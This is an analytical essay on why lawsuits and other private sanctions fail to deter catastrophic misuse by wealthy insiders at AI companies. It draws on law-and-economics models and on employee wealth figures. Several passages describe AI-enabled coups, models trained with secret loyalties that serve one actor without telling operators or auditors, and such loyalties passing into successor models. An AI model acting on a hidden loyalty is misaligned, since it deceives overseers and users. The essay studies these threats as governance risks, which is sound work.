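# Judgment-proof insiders at AI companies and the limits of private sanctions

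## What does it mean for an AI insider to be judgment-proof?

A person is judgment-proof when they cannot pay the damages a court awards against them. The term belongs to tort law, under which people sue over harm that others have done to them. A court may award a very large sum, but the winner can collect only what the loser owns, so victims are not fully compensated. Economists who study law are more interested in how this affects people's behavior before the harm. Because people can lose no more than they own, the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage they might do exceeds their wealth.

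*The Judgment Proof Problem*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1986), illustrates this with a person who owns $30,000 and might cause an accident that leaves them owing $100,000. This person will treat that accident exactly like one that leaves them owing $30,000, because either would cost them everything they have. The victim bears the other $70,000, which doesn't affect how careful the person chooses to be.

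Some lawyers use "judgment-proof" only for people with no assets. Shavell applied it to anyone who cannot pay the full amount they owe, and this broader sense suits AI companies better because many of the people who work in them are far from poor. In this sense, whether someone is judgment-proof depends on the size of the claim. An engineer with $5 million can pay for a wrecked car but is judgment-proof against a claim for $1 billion. Firms can be judgment-proof too. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers whether frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most advanced general-purpose models, are judgment-proof, and lists a lack of assets to cover potential liabilities among the things that can distort a firm's incentives.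 (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.) But a company may be able to pay a claim a thousand times larger than an employee's assets, so the employee can be judgment-proof when the company is not.

### Who the insiders are

An insider, a term from security work, is a person with authorised access to an AI company's models, code, computers or decisions. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* quotes a definition of insider risk, written with American national security in mind, that covers people who use their access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Threats can deter only the witting ones, because someone who does harm unwittingly, such as an employee whose password a hacker has stolen, isn't choosing to do it.

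*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists four groups that might secretly tamper with an AI system: insiders, nation-states, terrorist organisations and AI agents with aims of their own. These groups overlap, since a foreign intelligence service can recruit an employee or plant one. An employee backed by a foreign government may also be able to move abroad afterwards, so the threat of a lawsuit at home may deter them less.

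What an insider could do depends a good deal on the job. The fullest account is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research group that studies AI strategy. They point out that engineers and other technical staff often fine-tune models, or train existing models further for some purpose, and that any such training could produce a model that acts against the company's own rules for it. Many employees can also use versions that lack most of the safeguards in the public ones. A security administrator may never train a model, but administrators control who can enter each system and keep the records of what people did there, so a corrupt one could let in an accomplice or help steal a model.

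A research lead influences what a new model learns and which projects get computing power, and could steer both towards a private end. A chief executive can do much of this by giving instructions, and can also ask for exceptions. Forethought describes a chief executive who demands unrestricted and unmonitored use of the strongest models, citing their own productivity. It doubts that employees could do much to prevent this, and regards senior executives as the most serious insider threat. That is a problem for any scheme that relies on the company's leadership to punish insiders.

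Much insider misconduct would be familiar, such as selling a trade secret to a competitor, and an ordinary lawsuit may deal with it well enough. A catastrophic insider act, meaning a deliberate misuse of access that causes far more harm than the insider could repay, is harder to deal with.

### What a catastrophic act might look like

The most extreme such act is a coup, an illegal seizure of control over a state. Coups have always needed people's cooperation. In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that military plotters usually succeed by persuading the rest of the armed forces that everybody else has already accepted the coup, so that no one wants to be the first to resist. The plotters may need only a minority of the troops, but in an established democracy soldiers are very unlikely to join. After the coup, they also need officials and workers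 to keep the country running. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate or tell others what they know.

Forethought argues that sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who might refuse orders. An institution could, for example, replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. This could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, an AI company builds a system to do the work of its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The company then has a workforce that will carry out unethical orders if they are legal, including orders that help prepare for a coup. A lawsuit would have little basis at that stage, because nobody has yet suffered a loss and the orders may have been lawful.

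Loyalty can also be hidden. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. The paper reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that audits that look only at a model's behaviour miss them. It also cites a frontier model, already in public use, that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is far from plotting on someone's behalf, but it shows that a widely used product can lean towards one person. Forethought worries more that once AI systems build their own successors,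 a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and eventually into systems that armies and governments use.

The remaining danger in the report is that a few people might have sole use of AI that far outperforms human experts at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning or persuasion. This would be dangerous even if the AI had no hidden loyalties. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never sell access to the most dangerous abilities. If progress speeds up, a lead of a few months could become a very large advantage. The dangers also reinforce one another, since an executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build hidden loyalties into the next model.

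All of this rests on argument and invented scenarios, not on an actual case. Davidson and his co-authors said in April 2025 that these dangers would require AI far more capable than the systems of that date, and that the first two also depend on governments and armies using such systems. AI has advanced a lot since then, though the second condition is as much political as technical. Davidson and his co-authors also suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they found the means already within reach. A modest penalty could help deter someone like that, but it would do much less against a person who had planned for years.

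### Private sanctions and the state

A private sanction is a penalty that private parties set or claim. Damages are the standard case. A contract may also require an employee who breaks its terms to pay a fixed sum or to forfeit something, such as unpaid bonuses or shares they have not yet received. An employer can also dismiss people. The state can impose fines and prison sentences, and it can use prior restraint, which means stopping something before it happens, for instance by refusing a licence or ordering a halt to the work.

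Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, sorts methods of enforcing law by the type of sanction, when it is applied and who initiates it. Damages are money paid after the harm, at the victim's request. Prison takes away liberty, usually at the request of a public prosecutor, and can follow a failed attempt that hurt no one. Timing matters greatly when an insider attempts to seize power, because victims may have no good opportunity to sue afterwards.

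The border between private and public enforcement has moved over time. For centuries, England relied on private individuals to enforce much of its criminal law, rewarding them with a bounty or a share of the fine when they caught offenders. It abandoned this system only in the nineteenth century. Landes and Posner (1974) recount this history in *The Private Enforcement of Law* and observe that private enforcement is still everywhere. In contract, tort and property law, the state provides little more than the courts, and the parties do the rest. Many agreements hold without the courts because someone who cheats a business partner loses that partner's future business.

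Even "little more than the courts" includes a public officer when the loser of a private damages claim refuses to pay. California Courts' guide *How to collect a judgment* warns people who have won a case that the court will not collect the money for them. If they want the sheriff to take or freeze the debtor's property, they first need a writ of execution, a court order that tells the sheriff to enforce the judgment. The winner can also start the process of collecting from the debtor's wages, but only the sheriff or another "levying officer" can get the money from the employer, according to California Courts' *How to collect your money*.

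Dismissal is the private sanction that relies least on courts and police. A company can cancel an engineer's access in an afternoon without a judge's permission. But someone with authority over the person has to make the decision, and only the board has authority over a chief executive. The board has to notice the problem and be willing to act. If the dismissed person refuses to leave or keeps control of the computers, the company will also have to call the police.

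Private sanctions against a catastrophic insider act therefore have two limits. The first is ability to pay. Even if judges are honest and sheriffs diligent, a creditor cannot take money that the insider does not have. The second is reach, meaning whether courts and their officers still have power over the insider after the act. A chief executive with $20 billion could pay for a very large amount of harm, but would pay nothing if the act had given them control of the officers who enforce judgments.

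The state can overcome the first limit more easily than the second. Its fines, like damages, are limited by what the offender has. Landes and Posner assume in their model that nobody can collect a fine larger than the offender's resources, and that a larger one would deter no more. Prison avoids this limit, and Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, gives as one reason for nonmonetary penalties that the sum needed to deter someone may be more than they own. But prison, like damages, works only if the legal system can reach the person. How advanced AI might put someone beyond that reach is a separate question from how much money they have.

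### Why a deliberate act is different from an accident

Most of the theory of judgment-proof people is about accidents. In Shavell's 1986 model, people doing something risky decide how much care to take, and more care makes an accident less likely. Nobody in the model wants the accident. People with too few assets take too little care, or take up risky activities they should avoid, because part of the loss will fall on others.

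An insider who sets out to seize power wants the result, so a penalty must outweigh the value they place on it to deter them. *An Economic Theory of the Criminal Law* (Posner, 1985) gives the example of a jewel worth $1,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a thief. Even if the law always catches the thief, damages of $1,000 would compensate the owner but leave the thief well ahead. Damages of $10,000 would only make stealing and buying equally attractive, so the penalty has to be higher, say $11,000. A careless driver, by contrast, gains only a little saved time or trouble, and damages equal to the harm will usually outweigh that. No one knows how much control of a country is worth to someone who wants it, and for some people no sum of money may match it.

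Deliberate wrongdoers also try to conceal what they do. A thief often succeeds, whereas most accidents happen during lawful, public activity and are hard to hide. Posner's remedy is to set damages at the harm divided by the probability that the wrongdoer will have to pay. If a theft does $10,000 of damage and the thief pays only one time in ten, damages must be $100,000 for the expected payment to equal the harm. Someone with $50,000 could compensate the victim in full but would be judgment-proof against the larger penalty that secrecy makes necessary for deterrence.

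Mandatory insurance, the usual remedy for accidents, is also much weaker against intentional wrongs. Insurers generally refuse to cover them because a policyholder could commit the act, keep the proceeds and leave the insurer to pay the damages.

Posner concluded that criminal law exists mainly for people without much money and that the threat of being sued keeps the affluent in line "for the most part". Some rich AI insiders could pay almost any judgment for an ordinary wrong, so for those wrongs they belong among Posner's affluent. But his reason for using criminal law is that some offenders cannot pay the sum needed to deter them, and for a catastrophic act even a billionaire could not pay it.

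## Why does a limit on what someone can pay weaken deterrence?

Shavell's accident model is a short formula, and most of the reasoning behind it also applies to deliberate acts. A person spends *x* on care, in money or effort. The chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as care rises, but each extra unit of care reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does *h* of harm to someone else, and the person who causes it has assets worth *y*.

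On average, care and accidents together cost society *x* + *p*(*x*)·*h*. The best level of care is the one that makes this total smallest. Under strict liability, people pay for every accident they cause, however careful they were, so someone who can pay in full bears the whole total and has every reason to choose the best level. But since nobody can pay more than they own, what a person actually tries to minimise is

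*x* + *p*(*x*)·min(*y*, *h*),

where min(*y*, *h*) means the smaller of the two amounts.

The person in Shavell's example owns $30,000 and could do $100,000 of harm. If the chance of an accident is 10% and a $2,000 precaution would halve it, the precaution prevents $5,000 of harm on average, which is more than it costs. But it saves this person only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so they skip it. In general, people add care until the last dollar they spend on it saves them only a dollar in expected payments. That point should be where −*p*′(*x*)·*h* = 1, where *h* is the harm, but someone whose assets *y* cannot cover the harm stops earlier, where −*p*′(*x*)·*y* = 1. Shavell proved that people take no care below a certain level of wealth, and that above it their care rises with their assets.

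Limited assets also encourage people to do risky things that they should not do at all. In the example, the activity costs society $7,000 even with the precaution, which costs $2,000 and leaves $5,000 in average harm. The activity is therefore worth doing only if its benefit exceeds $7,000. But the person can skip the precaution and run a 10% risk of losing $30,000, which costs them $3,000 on average, so they will go ahead for any benefit above that.

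A limit on what someone can pay weakens negligence rules less than strict liability. Under negligence, people pay only if they took less care than the law requires. The person with $30,000 would therefore take the $2,000 precaution, because skipping it would cost them $3,000 on average, and taking it means they owe nothing even if an accident follows. Anyone with more than $20,000 has reason to take the precaution under negligence, whereas under strict liability only people with more than $40,000 do. But negligence does less to discourage risky activities themselves, because people who take the required care don't have to pay for the harm that remains, however rich they are.

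Even the advantage for care may be smaller than it looks. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* that careless defendants can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, this is true of half the accidents. If careless people pay only for the other half, skipping the precaution costs someone with $30,000 an average of $1,500, so they skip it again.

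Limited wealth can also lead to too much care. Shavell assumed that spending on care does not reduce the money victims can claim. *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002), which builds on work by the economist T. Randolph Beard, examines what happens when it does. A railway that spends $1 million on crossing gates has $1 million less to lose in court. If an accident would bankrupt the railway anyway, the victims in effect pay for the gates when one happens, because they collect $1 million less. A dollar of care therefore costs the railway only 1 − *p*(*x*) dollars on average, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at care level *x*. Over some range of wealth, this discount makes the railway spend more than it should. The discount is tiny for rare disasters. If the chance of an accident is one in a thousand, a dollar of care still costs 99.9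 cents.

### Evidence from polluting companies

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used a change in American pollution law to test whether limits on liability change real conduct. Companies often own factories through subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies. A parent company does not ordinarily have to pay its subsidiary's debts, so it can lose little more than what it put into the subsidiary. But Superfund, the 1980 law on cleaning up toxic sites, also made the "operator" of a site liable, and federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent counted as one. In seven of the regional circuits, a parent could be liable for controlling its subsidiary or, in three of those seven, merely for having the power to control it. The other circuits made parents pay only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in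 *United States v. Bestfoods*.

Parents in those seven circuits thus gained protection that parents elsewhere already had. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of circuits from 1994 to 2003, using emissions data on 6,953 parent companies. They compared each plant with others that had the same parent and with others that used the same chemicals, so a parent's financial troubles or a fall in demand for one chemical should not have distorted the results. In the five years after the ruling, toxic waste released into the ground rose by 5–9% at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. Pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes fell by 15–17%. Output and employment did not measurably change.

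In Shavell's terms, the companies took less care but did not increase their activity. Most of the extra pollution came from subsidiaries in weaker financial health, as the theory predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay for the harm itself. Investors seem to have recognized the value of this protection, since shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% around the time the Supreme Court heard the case.

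The regulator's behavior may also explain part of the results. Akey and Appel note that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) may have become reluctant to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency once it could no longer recover much from their parents. It had reason to be reluctant, since three companies that they list faced cleanup claims of between $2.1 billion and $4.8 billion, filed for bankruptcy and paid only a fraction of the claims. The change in pollution was also modest, perhaps because a separate law still regulated waste at working plants. Pollution is an unwanted by-product, so the results are evidence more about carelessness than about intentional harm.

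Companies can also structure themselves so that the limit protects them. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes an analysis of 7,400 American businesses belonging to the 67 largest chemical groups. Subsidiaries often cannot afford cleanup or penalties, so regulators have to sue the companies above them in the chain of ownership. Concentrating pollution in subsidiaries does not prove that the groups were trying to avoid liability, since companies also create subsidiaries for tax and financing reasons. But if they were, they chose to be judgment-proof where the risk is greatest.

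### From accidents to deliberate acts

An insider who is thinking of misusing their access has to decide whether to act at all, and compares what they would gain with what they expect to lose. Let *V* be the gain, expressed in money, and *H* the harm to others. Let *w* be the insider's reachable wealth, meaning the assets that a creditor could actually seize. Finally, let *c* be the chance that someone identifies the insider, wins in court and collects, supposing that courts still have power over them. (An act that might put the insider beyond the courts weakens the threat further.) If creditors cannot seize the gain itself, the threat of a lawsuit deters the insider only when

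*V* < *c*·min(*H*, *w*).

Suppose an insider has $50 million that creditors can reach, the act would do $100 billion of harm, and the chance of having to pay is 80%. Someone with unlimited wealth would expect to pay $80 billion, but this insider expects to pay only 80% of $50 million, or $40 million. The prospect of a lawsuit will therefore stop them only if the act is worth less than $40 million to them, even though it would do 2,500 times that much harm to others.

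The threat can deter larger gains when creditors can take the gain too, as they might if it were money in a bank account. The insider would then keep the gain only in the 20% of cases where nobody collected, and the threat would deter gains of up to $200 million. But a creditor cannot seize influence over a government and sell it, or take back a model that the buyer has already copied.

Some changes to the example move the limit and others do not:

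| Change to the example | The lawsuit deters gains below |
|---|---|
| None | $40 million |
| The act does ten times as much harm | $40 million |
| The court triples the damages | $40 million |
| Collection becomes certain | $50 million |
| The insider's reachable wealth doubles | $80 million |
| Creditors can also seize the gain | $200 million |

Better detection helps, but it can't raise the insider's expected payment above their wealth unless creditors can also take the gain. Switching from strict liability to negligence would not help. Negligence works better for accidents because people who behave properly owe nothing, but an insider who leaves the company's models alone already owes nothing under strict liability. The choice between the two rules matters more for the company, which has to decide how carefully to guard against its own staff.

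The threat of a lawsuit also gives an insider no reason to limit the damage once it is certain to exceed what they own. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found a similar effect in accidents where people can control how much harm they do. In one example, a ship's owner can buy navigation equipment, which makes a wreck less likely, and lifeboats, which save lives after one. If a wreck without lifeboats would take everything the owner has, they may accept that risk and buy none. They may then spend more than usual on navigation, since a wreck would now cost them everything. Similarly, if selling a stolen dangerous model to one buyer would already do more harm than an insider could ever repay, the threat of damages gives them no further reason not to publish it for the whole world.

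### Why larger awards do not help

Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss in order to punish or deter. These damages would add nothing against the insider in the example, because the insider would lose $50 million whether the court awarded $100 billion or $300 billion.

Punitive damages can help deter someone with limited wealth if the harm they cause varies and is sometimes small enough for them to pay. Suppose someone with $30,000 causes accidents, half of which do $10,000 of harm and half $40,000. The average harm is $25,000, but they pay only $20,000 on average because they cannot fully cover the larger accidents. A court could make up the difference by charging $20,000 for each smaller accident. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that this can fully correct the person's incentives only if their assets at least equal the average harm. They add that courts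 could get the same result more simply by charging the average harm every time, without finding out what each defendant owns. Neither method would do much about a catastrophe. If the average harm is $100 billion, someone with $50 million has one two-thousandth of the assets required.

For lesser misconduct, Posner's remedy of setting the award at the harm divided by the chance of payment can still work. If that chance is 80%, an insider with $50 million could pay the enlarged award for harms of up to $40 million. For larger harms, the required award would exceed what the insider has.

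### Getting away with it and being unable to pay

A person who escapes a lawsuit and a person who loses one but has no money both pay less than they should, and economists long treated the two as the same problem. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, analysed how such underpayment weakens the incentive to take care three years before Shavell's paper, assuming that people consider only their average losses and cannot buy liability insurance. Later writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" almost interchangeably.

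In the simplest accident model, a limit on what someone can pay has the same effect as a chance of escaping liability. A person who owns $30,000 and is always held liable for $100,000 of harm expects to pay $30,000 per accident. A rich person who would pay in full but has only a 30% chance of facing a claim expects to pay the same amount, so both take the same care. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue that the two effects differ in more realistic cases. A chance of escape reduces every expected payment by the same proportion, while a lack of assets caps payments on large claims and leaves small ones unchanged.

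A low chance of having to pay and a limit on what someone can pay both weaken deterrence, but they call for different remedies. Suppose a chief executive with $10 billion and an engineer with $5 million could each secretly do $100 million of harm. The executive hides evidence well and has only a 5% chance of having to pay, while the engineer is certain to be caught. Each expects to lose $5 million. If courts multiplied the damages by 20, the executive would face a $2 billion bill, which they could pay, and their expected loss would rise to $100 million, the full amount of the harm. The engineer's would stay at $5 million. Better records of who did what inside the company would also raise only the executive's expected loss. To make the engineer face a larger loss, somebody else would have to put money at risk, or the penalty would have to be something other than money.

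Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan use the idea of a disappearing defendant to cover defendants whom nobody can find, as well as cases where the victim cannot prove what caused the harm, the time limit for suing has passed, or the claim is too small to be worth bringing. Causation could be especially hard to prove at an AI company. Many people contribute to training a model, so if it later turns out to favour somebody's interests, victims may struggle to show whose work was responsible.

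The two failures can also occur together. The expected payment is then the chance of payment times an already limited amount, as in the condition for deliberate acts. Limited assets can also reduce the chance of payment. In Miceli and Segerson's model, victims will not sue if the defendant's remaining assets would not cover both sides' legal costs, so the poorest defendants escape liability entirely, even when everyone knows what they did.

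### How real insiders might differ

The condition for deterrence assumes that an insider weighs a gain only against the loss of present assets. Trout criticises the basic judgment-proof model for counting only the money a firm has now, when owners of a bankrupt firm may also lose its future profits. An insider could similarly lose a career, a reputation and the respect of colleagues. If the insider in the example valued those at $30 million and would lose them whenever creditors collected, the limit would rise from $40 million to $64 million. This could matter a lot to a young engineer with few savings and decades of high pay ahead. But these losses only raise the limit. They do not make it grow with the harm the act does.

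Trout also doubts that money at risk has much influence on the people who run AI companies. Trout guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. This is an intuition about accidents, with no data behind it, but it is a reason not to assume that leaders would respond smoothly to each extra dollar of liability.

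Overconfidence weakens deterrence because insiders act on their own estimate of the chance of paying. Trout cites research describing the founders of technology start-ups as unusually optimistic, overconfident and willing to take risks. An optimist may know how often other people get caught and still expect to do better. If the insider with $50 million believed the chance of paying was 20% when it was really 80%, the threat would deter only gains below $10 million. The average insider's estimate matters less than the estimates of the few most likely to act. Out of thousands of people with access, the one who attempts something drastic is likely to badly underestimate the risk. Trout similarly suggests that the company willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the dangers.

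People also differ in how they feel about risk. The condition treats an 80% chance of losing $50 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $40 million. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan make the same kind of assumption, but say that it suits firms better than individuals, most of whom dislike risk. People who dislike risk would demand a larger gain before risking everything they own, so their true limit is somewhat above $40 million, while the limit for people who enjoy risk is below it.

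Insiders motivated by ideology are harder to deter. Some would give up everything they own for a cause, which means they value the gain more than their wealth. If creditors cannot seize that gain, a lawsuit will not deter them even if they are certain to be caught. They may also care little about money, so that losing $50 million feels like losing much less. The threat of prison could help, but people willing to lose a fortune may also be willing to go to prison.

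Yet the same condition suggests that lawsuits can deter some very harmful acts. Deterrence depends on how much the insider gains, and people sometimes do enormous harm for small rewards. Suppose an engineer with $5 million has an 80% chance of having to pay all of it. The threat of a lawsuit should deter them from taking a bribe of less than $4 million, even for leaking a model that could do billions of dollars of damage. It could also discourage accomplices who have little to gain from somebody else's attempt to seize power. But a rich plotter can offer more. A chief executive with billions could easily pay twenty engineers $5 million each, or $100 million in total, though each extra accomplice might report the plot.

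## How much could an AI insider be made to pay?

A lawsuit can threaten only the wealth a court can reach, and many AI insiders became much richer in late 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at $83 each. At that price, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*).

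Many employees hold much less than the average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate by the investment firm Hill that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and about 600 have more than $100 million, which leaves around 2,500 with $10 million or less. Much of the wealth is in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees held about 1.8 billion options that let them buy shares at an average of $2.91 each, so each option was worth about $80 when the shares went on sale. But employees could sell only 10% of their stock on the first day and have to wait for the company's 2026 results before selling another 35%.

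OpenAI staff have turned more of their shares into cash. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to HODL FM's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They averaged about $11 million each, and more than 75 of them reached the $30 million limit. OpenAI bought another $7 billion of shares from its staff in August 2026, according to 赵 in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*. A creditor can seize money in a bank account more easily than shares that can't be sold yet, but the owner can also move the money abroad more easily.

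Founders are much wealthier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, puts each co-founder's stake at about 240 million shares, which were worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. Very little of that is cash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026) reports that the seven took a total of nearly $2 billion out of the share sale, or less than $300 million each. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, is far richer. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск збільшив статки до $890 млрд* (2026) reports that Forbes put his wealth at $890 billion as of 1 December.

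Engineers who live mainly on a salary are at the other end. Suppose one of them earns $400,000 a year, has no company shares and owns $2 million in assets, made up of $700,000 in ordinary savings, $500,000 in a retirement account and $800,000 in home equity. These figures are invented to help work out how much of a person's property a creditor could take.

### What the law protects from creditors

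American law lets debtors keep a surprising amount. *The Judgment-Proof Society* (Gilles 2006) argues that most Americans are judgment-proof because of these protections rather than because they are poor. Most states protect everything in a tax-qualified retirement account. States also protect the value of a home, up to a limit set by each state. If the engineer's state protects $500,000, a creditor can reach the other $300,000 of the house and the $700,000 in savings, for a total of $1 million, or half of what the engineer owns.

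A creditor can garnish the engineer's wages, meaning that the employer pays part of them to the creditor, but the law protects at least 75%. A creditor could therefore take at most $100,000 a year from a $400,000 salary, and less after tax. The engineer is also unlikely to keep the job after misusing the company's models.

Wealthier people can put property in a trust, which holds it for someone's benefit without that person owning it. In some circumstances, creditors cannot take property held this way. Courts can undo a transfer that a debtor made to cheat creditors, but an insider who plans an act years ahead can move the property before having any creditors.

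Gilles explains that plaintiffs in contract cases can often have the defendant's property frozen before the case ends, but plaintiffs suing over a wrong such as an injury almost never can, unless they show something like an attempt to hide assets. Even defendants who have not planned ahead therefore tend to have several years to rearrange what they own. Gilles quotes the bankruptcy scholar Lynn LoPucki's view that probably most individuals and businesses are already judgment-proof or could become so between the start of a lawsuit and the judgment. Lenders with an earlier claim on a house or other property also get paid before the plaintiff.

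Gilles cites an estimate by the consultancy Tillinghast that personal liability cost Americans $84 billion in 2003, of which uninsured or underinsured people paid only 2% themselves. This partly reflects how well insurance works for road accidents. Insurance would not cover an insider who does deliberate harm, and the protections that shield homes, pensions and wages from creditors still apply to nearly all intentional wrongs.

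Gilles points out that the law is much harsher on people who default on student loans. The government can take part of their wages, tax refunds and Social Security payments without going to court, and annual collections more than doubled between 1998 and 2004. Similar powers against people who commit deliberate wrongs would help many ordinary victims but would do very little about a catastrophe. Even if the law protected nothing, a creditor could take only $2 million from the engineer instead of $1 million.

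### Reachable wealth compared with the harm

Tax is the main deduction for the researcher and the founder. A Californian who turns options into shares can lose around half the gain to tax. Founders who have held their shares for years pay a lower rate, but a forced sale of 240 million shares would probably push the price down. A rough guess is that creditors could reach half of either person's paper wealth, which happens to be the same fraction as for the engineer. That would be $50 million for a researcher with $100 million in shares, and $10 billion for a founder with $20 billion.

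Anthropic's co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. A founder who had already done so would have $4 billion left on paper, and creditors usually cannot recover a genuine gift to charity. The table shows how much of each harm these people could pay for.

| Insider | Reachable wealth | Share of $1 billion | Share of $100 billion | Share of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
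| Salaried engineer | $1 million | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| Senior researcher with shares | $50 million | 5% | 0.05% | 0.005% |
| Founder after giving away 80% | $2 billion | all | 2% | 0.2% |
| Founder | $10 billion | all | 10% | 1% |
| Founder as rich as Musk | $445 billion | all | all | about 45% |

The researcher has fifty times as much to lose as the engineer. If each had an 80% chance of having to pay, the threat of a lawsuit should deter the researcher from taking a bribe of less than $40 million, and the engineer from taking one of less than $800,000. But both could pay so little of a $100 billion harm that the difference between them would hardly matter to the victims.

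Founders are not judgment-proof for a harm of $1 billion. Someone as rich as Musk could pay even for a harm of $100 billion, so a lack of money would not weaken the threat of a lawsuit over it.

### Shares that fall because of the act

The figures in the table assume that the shares keep their value, which they may not do even in a normal week. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and were at around $88 four days later, according to *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026). The fall cost each co-founder about $5.6 billion on paper. Kommersant's *Илон Маск вновь стал триллионером* (2026) had put Musk's fortune above $1 trillion in early October, so by December it had shrunk by more than $100 billion.

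A catastrophic insider act could sharply reduce the company's share price. If someone at an AI company used its models to attack a power grid, customers might leave, regulators might shut the models down and victims might sue the company for everything it had. The insider's shares would then lose most of their value just when victims needed the money. Victims of a more harmful act might therefore be able to collect less from the insider.

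This is bad for victims but can slightly strengthen deterrence. Suppose that $40 million of the researcher's $50 million is in the company's shares, and that the act is certain to become public and to cut their price by 80%. The researcher loses $32 million in any case, even if nobody ever finds out who was responsible. Creditors, who succeed 80% of the time, can take only the remaining $18 million. The researcher's expected loss is

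$32 million + 0.8 × $18 million = $46.4 million,

compared with $40 million if the share price had held. Yet the most that victims can collect has fallen from $50 million to $18 million.

Colleagues would lose money as well. An Anthropic employee with $44 million in shares has a strong financial reason to report somebody who might destroy the company, and no court needs to be involved. But a falling share price deters only acts that become public and hurt the company. A hidden loyalty that nobody discovers would not affect the price, and an insider planning a public act could sell first. The limits on selling would slow this down, and a senior executive who suddenly sold everything would attract attention. OpenAI's purchases of staff shares weaken this deterrent, since an employee who has already taken $30 million in cash no longer depends on the company's future for that money.

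### Debts that survive bankruptcy

Gilles describes two protections that bankruptcy gives a debtor. Filing immediately stops nearly all lawsuits and collection efforts. At the end, the court normally grants a discharge, which cancels the remaining debts, so old creditors cannot claim the person's later earnings. A careless driver who owes $1 million can sometimes start again this way.

An insider who did deliberate harm usually could not escape the debt through bankruptcy. Under section 523(a)(6) of the US Bankruptcy Code, 11 U.S.C., a discharge does not cancel an individual's debt for "willful and malicious injury". The Supreme Court held in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) that the person must have intended the injury, not just the act that caused it. An engineer who sold an AI company's model to people they knew were planning an attack would probably still owe the debt after bankruptcy, but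 one who copied the model to show off to a friend and then lost control of the copy might not.

When a debt survives, the creditor may keep trying to collect it, but the debtor has no more money than before, and the protections for homes, retirement accounts and wages still apply. If the engineer found another job at $400,000 and worked for twenty years, a creditor could collect at most $2 million from wages. Adding the $1 million the engineer already had would bring the total to $3 million, or 0.3% of a $1 billion debt. Most states also add interest to unpaid judgments. Even at 1%, annual interest on $1 billion is $10 million, a hundred times what the creditor could take from the engineer's wages each year. The debt would therefore keep growing however long the engineer worked.

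The assumption of twenty years of work is also optimistic. A person in prison earns almost nothing, and someone who knows that a creditor will take a quarter of every paycheck for life has reason to work less or ask for payment in cash. The surviving debt still adds some deterrence, since it raises the engineer's possible loss from $1 million to at most $3 million.

### Anthony Levandowski and the $179 million judgment

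Google paid Anthony Levandowski, one of the engineers who built its self-driving cars, a $120 million bonus. He left in January 2016, and in April Uber agreed to buy Otto, the self-driving truck company he had started. The deal gave him an indemnity, a promise to pay certain legal claims against him, which Uber partly guaranteed. This history comes from *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (2022), which Levandowski's own lawyers, Keller Benvenutti Kim, wrote for the bankruptcy court.

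Google began arbitration, a private alternative to a court case, against Levandowski in October 2016. That December he set up a charitable trust, and soon afterwards he put $7 million into it. Three years later, the arbitrators ruled that he had broken a contract not to poach Google's employees. He had to repay the bonus, and interest and legal fees brought the total to about $179 million, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. A California court confirmed the award on 4 March 2020, and he filed for bankruptcy the same day. He estimated his assets at between $50 million and $100 million, according to NDTV. By that estimate, he owed at least $79 million more than he had, which made him judgment-proof even though he was very rich.

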